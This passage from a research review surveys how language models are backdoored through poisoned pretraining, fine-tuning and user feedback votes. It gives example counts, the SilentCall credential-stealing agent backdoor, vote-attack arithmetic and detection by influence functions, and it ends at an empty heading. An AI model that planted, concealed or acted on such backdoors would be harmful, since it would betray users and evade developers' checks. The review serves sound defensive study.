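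The effects add up only while the changes are small. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses a mathematical model simple enough to solve exactly. In this model, a higher proportion of poisoned examples can increase the response to a weak trigger but reduce the response to a strong one.

### Steps, forgetting and the order of examples

If unrelated clean text doesn't steadily push a model in any one direction, the amount of text it has already been trained on should make little difference to how easily it learns a backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested this with Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers published copies saved during pretraining. They took copies that had been trained on 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of text and trained each on the same poisoned batches for their English-to-German backdoor. At the same learning rate, all three learned the backdoor after about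 four batches.

When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless examples first and poisoned ones last, they needed more poisoned examples to plant a backdoor after 10,000 harmless examples than after 1,000. They suggest that the harmless training moved the weights to a point where the backdoor is harder to learn, but say they have no good explanation.

Clean text can also weaken what a model learned earlier. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, into the pretraining of the open model OLMo. In one set of runs, the model trained on each passage ten times, once every 100 steps. The probability it assigned to the new facts jumped each time, then declined as training continued on other text. The decline followed a power law, fast at first and then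 slower. So the updates from unrelated text are individually small but do not cancel out completely.

A single exposure had about the same effect on a model trained on 170 billion tokens as on one trained on 1.5 trillion, which agrees with the Pythia result. The effect was larger on a model with 7 billion weights than on one with 1 billion. Exact repetition raised the probabilities more than paraphrase did, but its gain faded faster, and the two gains were about equal 2,000 steps after the first exposure. The final probability of a fact therefore depends on when and in what form it appeared in training, as well as how often. *LMEnt* (2025) likewise found that frequency alone does not determine which facts a model learns and forgets.

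The limited number of steps may also explain why poisoning takes many examples even when the trigger is unique. Souly and colleagues found that even 100 poisoned documents were too few to make a model produce gibberish, although by the mixture formula one would be enough, since it would supply all the evidence about what follows the trigger. They also found that models needed more poisoned examples when many of them were packed into the same batch. They hypothesize that a model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, and packing the examples together leaves fewer such steps.

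The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the learning rate, which scales the size of each training step. In experiments that fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 examples through OpenAI's API, a success rate above 80% required 90 poisoned examples at the lowest learning rate tested, but 20 were enough at a rate 16 times higher.

Some behaviours take far more training than others. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* used a rare string to trigger a more complex behaviour, in which the model acts as an agent. Models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights never showed this behaviour with 250 poisoned documents, but the larger model did with 50,000. Because the trigger was rare, the poisoned documents supplied nearly all the training text containing it in every run, but that is not enough if the model sees too few examples to learn the behaviour.

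### Why ordinary tests barely move

A small dose of poison can change a chosen output much more than it changes average performance. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, derive this for a model that has reached a smooth minimum of the loss on clean data. If a share ε of the training data is poisoned, then to a first approximation

shift in weights = −ε H⁻¹ g

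rise in clean loss = ½ ε² gᵀ H⁻¹ g

Here g is the gradient of the loss on the poisoned data, and H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the clean loss curves in each direction. The second line assumes that the test uses the same loss as training. The weights, and therefore the attacker's target, shift in proportion to ε. The clean loss rises only in proportion to ε², because the weights start at a minimum of the clean loss, where its slope is zero. Cutting the poisoning rate to a tenth would cut the effect on the target to a tenth and the increase in clean loss to a hundredth.

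The first equation also shows why a tiny ε can have a large effect. In the museum example, ε is n_p/N, where N is the number of documents in the corpus. In the direction that changes only the museum's opening year, the curvature of the clean loss is proportional to n_c/N, the share of documents that mention it. Dividing ε by this curvature cancels N, so the shift depends on n_p/n_c. This agrees with the mixture formula for small amounts of poison. Because few clean documents mention the opening year, a small number of poisoned ones can shift the model a long way in that direction.

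Real pretraining does not fit the smooth theory exactly. Halder and colleagues trained language models on data with larger shares of random poison than a targeted attack would use. The rise in perplexity on clean text followed a non-integer power of ε, whereas the smooth theory allows only integer powers. The exponent also changed with model size and training time. As a modelling hypothesis, the researchers suggest that rare but informative examples and limited training time together cause the difference.

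### Influence functions

The same mathematics offers a way to ask which training examples were responsible for an output. An influence function estimates how the loss on an output z′ would change if the developer removed one example z and retrained the model. Sindlinger and colleagues give it as

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss at the model's final weights. A positive value means that removing z would raise the loss on z′, so z supported that output. The expression is the product of two gradients from the previous argument, corrected for how firmly the rest of the data holds the model in each direction. The idea comes from the statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017.

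The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Training of large models usually stops before that point, the loss is flat in many directions, and the standard corrections for these problems change what the formula estimates. The Hessian is also far too big to compute, with a billion billion entries for a model with a billion weights, so researchers use approximations. The crudest, GradSim, ignores the curvature and compares gradients. TrackStar and K-FAC estimate the curvature in simplified form.

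Sindlinger and colleagues tested all three on small models. They removed every sentence with a certain property from the training data, confirmed that the retrained model failed tests that the full model passed, and checked whether the influence scores pointed to the removed sentences. For one grammatical pattern, found in sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the property. For reflexives such as "himself", the best method reached only 30%, while an ordinary keyword search found them perfectly. For facts, the best result was 35% on one corpus and 26% on Wikipedia, where most of the top-scoring sentences mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris without France. Results were also weak in earlier work that they review on larger models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, where documents supporting a fact appeared among the top 500 in only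 30% to 55% of cases.

Poisoning adds another difficulty because poisoned examples work as a group. In the museum example with 50 clean documents, removing one of the 250 poisoned documents lowers the probability of the false year by only 0.06 percentage points, from 83.33% to 83.28%, because the other 249 still give that year. Multiplying that drop by 250 suggests that the whole group accounts for about 14 points, but removing the whole group would lower the probability from 83% to zero.

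Removing a suspected group of training examples and retraining the model would show whether those examples changed what it learned, but retraining takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used influence functions to find sentences that indirectly teach models grammar, then checked the results by retraining. The checks took about 5,700 GPU-hours, even though the models had learned from no more than about 100 million words or word pieces.

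## How many poisoned examples are needed

Researchers used to measure the amount of poisoned data as a share of the training data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining corpus in 2024. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so an attack that needs a fixed share becomes harder as models grow. But Souly and colleagues used just 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in a model trained on 260 billion tokens. Poisoning 0.1% of that corpus would have taken 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length.

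### Gibberish after a trigger phrase

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, which is the best use of computing power according to a common rule of thumb. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount, making eight combinations of model size and amount of text. They tested each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each, for a total of 72 models.

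Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers scattered these documents randomly through the training data. They chose gibberish output partly because they could test for it right after pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests would not show up then, because the model has not yet learned to refuse them.

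Each model continued 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and the researchers compared the perplexity of the continuations. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing evenly among 50 tokens at every step. Without the trigger, the two largest models stayed below about 30, according to charts published by Anthropic. Anthropic worked on the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers counted an attack as successful once the trigger raised perplexity by 50, at which point the text was clearly degraded.

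The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

With 250 poisoned documents, though, the results still varied by model size. In Anthropic's charts, perplexity ended about 240 higher in the smallest model and 400 to 500 higher in the two largest. With 500 documents, the increase was between about 355 and 460 in all four sizes. The charts also suggest that the larger models needed fewer than 250. Their output began to break down after they had read roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, while the smallest model's did so after 150 to 250. The researchers did not train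 any models with a smaller total, such as 150 documents, so the exact minimum is unknown.

### Switching from English to German

To save computation, Souly and colleagues tested their language-switching backdoor by continuing to pretrain Pythia-6.9B from a copy saved halfway through its pretraining, instead of pretraining new models. In each poisoned passage, the 300 tokens after the trigger were a German translation of the original text.

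In one experiment, researchers trained models for 300 steps at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. The attack succeeded at similar rates across runs once the models had been trained on the same number of poisoned passages, even though the models with low poisoning rates had been trained on far more clean text by that point.

It also made little difference whether poisoned batches came at every step, every second step or every fifth step. Raising the poisoned share of those batches from 10% to 50% increased the number of poisoned examples needed, but an attacker whose pages are scattered across the web would rarely face this problem, because few of the pages would land in the same batch.

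Four fully poisoned batches of 1,024 passages each, about 4,000 in all, were enough to teach Pythia this backdoor. Spreading the poisoned passages out would probably have reduced that number, though not necessarily to 250. The number of examples needed stayed constant for one behaviour under one training method.

When the researchers continued training on clean text only, the backdoor's success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 further steps, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. How quickly it fell depended on how the poisoned examples had been arranged, but Souly and colleagues drew no general rule from the three arrangements they compared. One run dropped faster than another at first but ended higher. Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Right after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German for phrases that only resembled the trigger,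 but it soon stopped, which would make the backdoor harder to find by accident. On seven standard tests, a poisoned model's scores stayed within one percentage point of the original's.

### Fine-tuning through OpenAI's service

Souly and colleagues repeated the language-switching experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning API. They uploaded sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 question-and-answer pairs, nearly all in English. In the poisoned examples, the question ended with the trigger and the answer was in German. The model trained on each example once.

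For all three dataset sizes, the success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest set but only 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. The evidence is weakest for the largest set, because the cost of training limited most of its settings to a single run.

The researchers fitted a formula to these results:

attack success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Here n is the size of the training set and β is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, raising n from 1,000 to 100,000 increases the β needed for 80% success by only about 17%. The formula does not predict β itself well. As printed, it gives 32 to 37 examples, well below the measured range, perhaps because the constant 0.9 is rounded, which would not affect the 17%. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas might fit the same data. The learning rate mattered much more than the amount of clean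 data, changing the number needed more than fourfold.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Again, making the training set a hundred times larger had little effect. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama, but they could not determine why because OpenAI does not publish the details of its training method.

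The harmful-request experiments are a weaker test than the German experiment of whether the amount of clean data matters. For every poisoned example, the researchers added one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. They enlarged the training set only with harmless questions, so there were always as many poisoned examples as clean examples closely resembling the attack. In the German experiment, every clean example was a question without the trigger and an answer in English, so adding clean data gave the model more examples of what to do when the trigger was missing.

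The order of the examples could matter more than their number. When the poisoned examples came first, training on 100,000 harmless examples afterwards reduced the attack's success rate on Llama nearly to zero. When they came last and the learning rate shrank during training, the attack also failed, because the final steps were too small to teach the model the behaviour.

Training that directly corrected the behaviour removed it much faster. The researchers took two GPT-3.5 Turbo models with the German backdoor and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. On the poisoned Pythia model, 2,000 corrective examples cut the rate almost to zero. However, the researchers knew which behaviour to correct, and a developer who has not noticed the backdoor may have no examples that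 address it. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive a realistic sequence of fine-tuning and preference training.

### When clean data does matter

Souly and colleagues used triggers that almost never appear in ordinary text, so by the mixture formula, extra clean text should make little difference. Their finding that only the number of poisoned examples matters therefore applies to contexts that appear almost exclusively in those examples, not to well-documented people or facts.

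For general damage to a model, the share is what counts. In the experiments by Halder and colleagues with random poison, perplexity on clean text rose approximately as

relative rise in perplexity ≈ C ε^a

where ε is the poisoning rate and C and a are constants fitted to the results. This kind of poison has no trigger. It competes with clean text everywhere, so adding clean text dilutes it.

The clearest replication for a backdoor comes from fine-tuning. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to upload the user's credentials through an extra tool call whenever the system date was in 2026. In 161 runs on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean examples from 795 to 3,181. They considered the backdoor installed if it worked in at least 90% of triggered conversations.

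No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that standard, even when nearly half the training set was poisoned. Success became common from about 1,000 examples, but showed no steady trend as the poisoning rate increased. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' findings, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold in these runs, compared with a hundredfold in the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments.

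Near the boundary, the result depended on chance. Four runs with the same data but different random seeds had success rates from 23% to 99.7%. Their training losses were almost the same, so a developer could not have told from the loss which of the four had learned the backdoor.

Clean examples did help keep the backdoor hidden. Of the 36 successfully poisoned models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 made the malicious call in no more than 2% of conversations without the trigger. Only 7 of the 27 models trained on more poisoned than clean examples stayed within that limit. An attacker who supplies the whole dataset, as a dishonest model publisher would, therefore has a reason to include plenty of clean data.

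Clarke and colleagues found backdoors that needed clean data to work. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for the name of a bird and received one that had gone out of use since the 19th century. They then asked the model unrelated questions. When the prompt mentioned Michael, 8.1% of the answers read as if they came from the 19th century. When the researchers added 20,000 examples in which users with other names received bird names still in use, the figure rose to 71.9%. Prompts with other names rarely produced such answers.

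Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone do not show whether the old-fashioned answers are linked to Michael or to questions about birds. The clean examples make this clear because they include the same questions without Michael, and their answers do not use the old names. General instruction data, which lacks this contrast, had no effect in this experiment.

The backdoor still required a minimum number of poisoned examples. In a related experiment with 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B learned it from about 500 poisoned ones. Adding more clean data could weaken the backdoor again once the average batch contained fewer than one poisoned example. The poisoning rate was again a poor predictor of the backdoor's strength, because the same rate could produce a strong backdoor in a large training set and none in a small one. A tester who trained a model on the suspicious examples alone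 would have badly underestimated their effect.

### The number depends on the behaviour

The minimum number of poisoned examples varies greatly between attacks. *PoisonForge* (2026), a set of fine-tuning tests on twelve models, used 10 poisoned examples, or 1% of the training set, to make models mention a chosen entity in their answers on one kind of task. The average success rate was 38.8%, and for eleven of the models the best result exceeded 70%. By contrast, 250 poisoned documents had no measurable effect in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. In that attack, the goal was to make an agent run a malicious command even after clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

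| Behaviour | Training and models | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen entity appears in answers on one task | Fine-tuning, 12 models | 10 | 38.8% success on average |
| German after a phrase | Fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50–90 | Success passed 80% |
| Gibberish after a phrase | Pretraining, 0.6 to 13 billion weights | 100 | Failed |
| Gibberish after a phrase | Pretraining, 0.6 to 13 billion weights | 250 | Worked at every size |
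| Hidden tool call in a chosen year | Fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B | Under 750 | Never reached 90% success |
| Hidden tool call in a chosen year | Fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B | About 1,000 or more | Often reached 90% success |
| Malicious command from an agent | Pretraining, then clean training; 0.6 to 4 billion weights | 250 | 0% success |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Poisoned examples range from short answers to long documents, and the learning rates and standards for success differ. For instance, *PoisonForge* reports an average over many attacks, while Pallakonda and colleagues asked whether a single run reached 90%. The models in the last row also went through several stages of clean training that the gibberish models did not. Even so, the range is wide enough to rule out 250 as a general threshold.

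The agent experiments also roughly test whether a constant number of poisoned documents has a constant effect for a harder behaviour. With 50,000 poisoned documents and a rare trigger, the final pass@32 rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, each trained on a corpus proportional to its size. These results neither confirm nor refute the claim, because each comes from a single run and results elsewhere in the study varied widely between seeds. Much less is known about complex behaviours than about gibberish.

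### Are larger models easier to poison?

In the main experiment by Souly and colleagues, larger models also had more clean data, so two effects could have cancelled out. If clean data weakens an attack a little, larger models must have been a little easier to poison for the number of poisoned documents needed to stay the same. In runs with half and twice the usual amount of text, the backdoor appeared in the two smallest models after about the same number of poisoned documents, so the amount of clean data had little effect for model size to offset.

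Other evidence suggests that model size has a stronger effect. Bowen and colleagues concluded in 2024 that larger models learn harmful behaviour from poisoned data more readily. According to the summary of their work in *Subliminal Corruption* (2025), backdoors were also harder to remove from larger models.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* isolated the effect of model size by training all its main models on the same 100 billion tokens at the same 0.1% poisoning rate. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the final pass@32 rate averaged 13.1% for the model with 0.6 billion weights, 51.9% for the one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% for the one with 4 billion. Three runs of the 1.7-billion-weight model ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, but the averages also rose with size for the rare trigger.

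Graf and colleagues found the opposite pattern after fine-tuning. They pretrained five models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, on text that favoured one of two competing companies, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often each model rated a statement favouring the attacker's choice as more probable than the same statement with the names swapped. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, this rate rose by 19 to 21 percentage points at every model size. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept 7.4 points of its 18.6-point rise, while the largest kept only 2.6 of its 19.0 points.

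At a poisoning rate of 0.001%, the rise before fine-tuning grew with model size, from 3.0 points to 11.2. But Graf and colleagues gave larger models proportionally more text, so the largest model was also trained on 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest. Those extra tokens alone may explain the difference.

The two studies can both be right. One tied a fixed command to a trigger, while the other shifted a preference between well-known companies, and clean fine-tuning might affect these two kinds of poisoning quite differently. The studies also used different fine-tuning data, and the model sizes they tested overlapped only between about 0.6 and 1.3 billion weights.

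Halder and colleagues found that, for general damage, both constants in their formula increased with model size. A larger C means more damage, but a larger exponent a makes the damage shrink faster as the poisoning rate ε falls. A larger model could therefore be damaged more than a smaller one at high poisoning rates and less at very low ones.

Except for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed, the models in these experiments were much smaller than the leading commercial ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that today's most capable systems include far larger mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. It cautions that a result about producing gibberish does not establish that 250 documents could teach such a model to steal data. Anthropic likewise says it is unclear whether the pattern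 holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as inserting faults into code or bypassing safety training.

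## Poisoning through user feedback

Users who click a thumbs-up button are rating a response they did not write, and their votes are pooled with those of many other people before training starts. Experiments on small models suggest that the fact that users don't write the responses gives less protection against poisoning than one might expect, and that pooling votes helps mainly when other people vote on the same subject.

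### From votes to training examples

A user's vote labels a prompt and response that the provider already has, and the provider can use such labels to train a reward model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reinforcement learning for ChatGPT combines reward signals from several sources, which can include user votes.

A developer can also skip the reward model and train the language model on the votes directly. Two common methods do this, one for single votes and one for pairs. Both compare the model with a frozen copy of itself from before the training, called the reference model:

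r(x, y) = ln [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π(y|x) is the probability the current model assigns to the whole response, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability the reference model assigns to it. At the start of training, r is 0 for every response, and it becomes positive for responses that training has made more probable.

The method for single votes is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), named after two psychologists who studied how people value gains and losses. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced it. In its simplest form, which gives upvotes and downvotes equal weight,

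KTO loss = average of 1 − σ(f β [r(x, y) − z₀])

where f is +1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The setting β determines how quickly an example's influence levels off. The term z₀ estimates how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference model, so that training rewards a change in the rated response and not a general drift. Single votes are cheaper and more plentiful than pairs, and KTO matched or beat the pair method in tests on models with 1 to 30 billion weights, so a company with a large store of thumbs-up data has good reason to use it.

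The method for pairs is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed:

DPO loss = average of −ln σ(β [r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)])

In this formula, y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the rejected one, and β controls how far the model may move from the reference model. Training raises the probability of y_w relative to y_l, most strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

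KTO has some resistance to bad labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an example has almost no effect once its r is far above or below z₀, so training tends to ignore votes that are very hard to fit. This resistance does little against a new attack, because r starts at 0 for both false and true responses.

### Why approval is enough

An upvote can only reinforce something that the model has said. Suppose a prompt leads the model to give a false answer with probability p and a true one with probability 1 − p, and the attacker upvotes the false answer whenever it appears. As in the museum example, let a single adjustable number s set the probability, so that p = 1/(1 + e^−s). At the start of KTO training, an upvote on the false answer raises s by an amount proportional to 1 − p. The attacker gets the chance to cast that vote with probability p, so for each attempt

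expected push ∝ p (1 − p)

| Probability of the false answer | Push from one upvote | Expected push per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

The push is largest when p is one half. It is zero if the model never gives the false answer, because the attacker has nothing to approve, or if the model always gives it, because approval can't make it more likely. Downvoting the true answer adds an equal expected push. The same expression holds for DPO, where the attacker needs one true and one false answer to form a pair. Two independent responses include one of each with probability 2p(1 − p), and the initial push from such a pair does not depend on p.

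An attacker with a limited number of queries does best with an answer the model gives half the time. An attacker with unlimited queries but only a few votes would do better with a rarer answer, since each vote on it has a larger effect.

Attackers choose the prompt, which gives them some control over p. Hillel and colleagues designed prompts to make the false answer appear about half the time. It appeared in 47% of samples from Qwen2.5-7B, 68% from Zephyr-7B and 43% from GPT-5, a much stronger commercial model that they tested but did not train. By the formula, even a rate of 68% gives 87% of the largest possible push.

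These percentages apply to the attacker's own artificial prompts. The formula does not predict how much of the change will carry over to other users' ordinary questions.

The formula also leaves out everyone else's votes. If a share v of the votes on a particular pair favours the false answer, the DPO loss is lowest when

odds of the false answer = reference odds × (v / (1 − v))^(1/β)

At β = 0.1, the exponent is 10. A false answer with a reference probability of 1% would rise to 37% if it won 60% of the votes and to 98% if it won 70%, but would fall to 0.02% if it won only 40%. A modest honest majority could therefore defeat an attacker, whereas in pretraining a false statement that makes up 40% of the continuations keeps about 40% of the probability. If only the attacker votes on a subject, v is 1 and the formula sets no upper limit, so the outcome depends on how long the training lasts.

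### Experiments with simulated votes

Hillel and colleagues tested the attack on Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, and checked the results on Qwen2.5-7B. Their standard training set had 2,000 examples; 200 were poisoned, and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. They simulated the votes by assigning a label to each response when they built the dataset, so the experiment involved no live service or real users.

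The revised version of their 2025 paper reports the following results for Zephyr-7B. In the forced-choice tests, the model picked between the attacker's answer and an acceptable one. In the open-ended tests, it wrote its own answer, and GPT-4o judged whether the answer showed the effects of the poisoning.

| Target | Test | Poisoned examples | Poisoned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | Forced choice | 200 of 2,000 | 51% or 65%, depending on the prompts; 5% before |
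| False financial news | Forced choice | 200 of 2,000 | 80.7%; 34% before |
| False financial news | Forced choice | 100, plus 10,000 clean | 73%; 34% before |
| Insecure code | Forced choice | 200 of 2,000 | 53% |
| Insecure code | Open-ended | 200 of 2,000 | 60% |
| False facts and news | Open-ended | Up to 2,000 of 5,000 | Did not take hold |
| False facts and news | Open-ended | 5,000 of 10,000 | 16% |
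| Invented animal, using DPO | Forced choice | 200 of 2,000 | 11% (wording ambiguous) |
| Invented animal, using DPO | Open-ended | 200 of 2,000 | 5% |

The false news included a large one-day fall in the stock market and an emergency rise in interest rates. Zephyr already chose such claims about a third of the time before the attack, which Hillel and colleagues attribute to small models' tendency to make things up when asked vague financial questions. The attack therefore strengthened an existing weakness. With the invented animal, Zephyr initially chose the denial 95% of the time, so the rise in that case is better evidence that votes can overturn a model's preference.

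The attack still worked in the run with 10,000 clean examples, where only 1% of the training set was poisoned. The clean data contained little or nothing about the attacker's subject, as with the rare triggers that Souly and colleagues tested.

Scores on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge and reasoning, rose by about 2% after the news attack and stayed near 60% after the attack with the invented animal. But TinyMMLU is also a multiple-choice test, so it might not show a decline in the model's own writing.

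### Choosing a false claim and stating it

In open-ended tests, poisoning had a much weaker effect on facts than on code. Hillel and colleagues ran 45 trials across ten mixtures of clean and poisoned data. With 10% to 40% of the 1,000 to 5,000 training examples poisoned, the model went back to its original answers when users asked about the invented animal or the news in plain words. The false claims appeared only in a preliminary test, where 5,000 poisoned examples made up half the training set and 16% of the model's answers contained the claims. A company would have to train on a very one-sided set of votes to get that result.

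Their explanation is that teaching a model a new concept is harder than changing its preference between things it already does. Zephyr already knew how to write code that skips a security check when connecting to a website, and the votes only had to make it do so more often. In terms of the formula, the insecure code probably had a fair chance of appearing in response to ordinary requests from the beginning, whereas the invented animal had almost none.

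Training settings may account for part of the gap, because the two kinds of test used differently trained models. For the open-ended tests, the researchers cut the learning rate to a fifth of its value in the forced-choice tests and trained for three passes instead of one, to keep the model from collapsing.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap with DPO. In its experiments, 10% of the preference pairs taught models to take a negative view of AI when the subject came up. The attack raised the share of negative answers on new prompts, but the preference the models had learned carried over only partly to what they wrote. A model can learn to rate one sentence above another and still be unlikely to write the higher-rated sentence on its own.

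In a control experiment, Hillel and colleagues dropped the restriction on the attacker and attached upvotes to false answers to plain questions, without any artificial prompt. With 200 such examples in 2,000, the model chose the false claim in 97% of forced choices and stated it in 93% of open-ended answers. Preference training can therefore teach new facts. However, a voting user's votes apply to artificial prompts, and much of their effect does not carry over to ordinary questions.

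The DPO results are harder to interpret. The paper states that poisoned choices appeared "in 11% relative to model prior to any fine tuning", which could mean 11% of all choices, an increase of 11 percentage points, or a relative increase of 11%. The researchers call the effect comparable to KTO's, but on any of these readings it is far below the 51% to 65% that KTO produced. This does not establish that DPO is safer, because the settings used may have suited one method better than the other. The researchers matched the two methods' settings as closely as they could, but Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the best learning rate for KTO is usually two to ten times that for DPO.

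### How much preference data earlier attacks needed

Researchers poisoned preference data before anyone tested ordinary users' votes. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) considered a dishonest annotator, whose job is to write prompts and pick the less harmful of two responses. The annotator adds a secret trigger word to some harmful prompts and picks the more harmful response. Like a voting user, the annotator does not write the responses. The researchers simulated the attack by changing part of a public dataset of roughly 42,500 comparisons and training Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights on it.

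The reward model was easy to corrupt. Without poisoning, the smaller version ranked the safe response above the harmful one in 73% of test pairs. Poisoning 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the data, lowered this to 42.5% for prompts with the trigger but left it at about 74% for prompts without it. The final language model was much more resistant. It kept refusing until about 5% of the comparisons, or about 2,100, were poisoned.

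Rando and Tramèr had expected the second stage to be harder, because the attacker controls neither the responses nor their scores during reinforcement learning. As in the argument about p, even a corrupted reward model can rarely reward a harmful response if the language model almost never gives one. A poisoning rate of 3% was enough when the researchers trained for two passes, or when they poisoned only prompts about murder, though that narrower backdoor worked poorly on other subjects.

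Two training passes over data that was 3% poisoned exposed the model to more poisoned prompts than one pass at 5%, but had less effect. Rando and Tramèr took this as a sign that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts, the opposite of what Hillel and colleagues concluded. Rando and Tramèr's evidence is thin, because showing a model the same prompts twice differs from showing it new ones, and they never varied the amount of clean data.

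Both conclusions could hold in their own settings. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analysed a simplified form of DPO in which the model scores each response by a weighted sum of fixed features. In this model, reversing one label shifts the gradient by a fixed amount, whatever the current weights are. To reach a chosen target exactly, an attacker must reverse at least

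number of labels ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β)

where g is the gradient of the clean loss at the attacker's target and ‖g‖ is its length. The clean loss is a sum over all comparisons, so g tends to grow with the number of comparisons that contradict the target. In the annotator's attack, every clean comparison taught the model to prefer safe responses, so more clean data would probably have meant more resistance. The ordinary feedback in the voting experiments had little to do with invented animals or false news. Yang and colleagues also cite a proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who adds new pairs may need a number proportional to the size of the original dataset.

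*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) compared 22 open models under the same DPO attacks. One attack poisoned 3% of the preference pairs by rewriting the preferred response to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. An attacker who can rewrite responses has more power than a user who can only vote on them. The average increase in such mentions ranged from 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9 in Qwen1.5-14B. Within Llama-3-8B, the increase ranged from 5.6 points for Tesla to 86.1 for Trump. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others.

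They also found that the logarithm of an entity's frequency rose roughly linearly with the poisoning rate. They concluded that even a minimal amount of poison can alter a model substantially, but their fit suggests otherwise at low rates. It implies that poisoning 0.1% of the data would increase Qwen1.5-14B's already tiny frequency of Tesla mentions by less than half.

The second attack in *PoisonBench* is closer to dishonest voting, since it mostly swapped the labels on existing responses and added a trigger to the prompt. With 5% of the pairs poisoned, helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points when the trigger was present, but truthfulness scores fell by only 2 to 20. Some models also responded to triggers absent from their training prompts, which testing only the known triggers would have missed. After training in which the years 2024 and 2025 marked poisoned prompts and 2022 and 2023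 marked clean ones, Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score dropped from about 63 to 28 for prompts dated 2026.

More recent experiments suggest that the training method matters as much as the amount of poison. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a similar backdoor in a small Qwen3 model by poisoning about 2% of its DPO pairs. Poisoning 5% of a reward model's data had almost no effect by itself, but it worked on larger models when the earlier fine-tuning data was also poisoned. Rando and Tramèr poisoned both stages in their main experiments for simplicity, but they reported that clean fine-tuning data did not stop their attack. The two papers used different models and judged harm differently, so it is unclear how often dishonest preferences alone can plant a backdoor when training uses a reward model.

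### The sycophancy episode of April 2025

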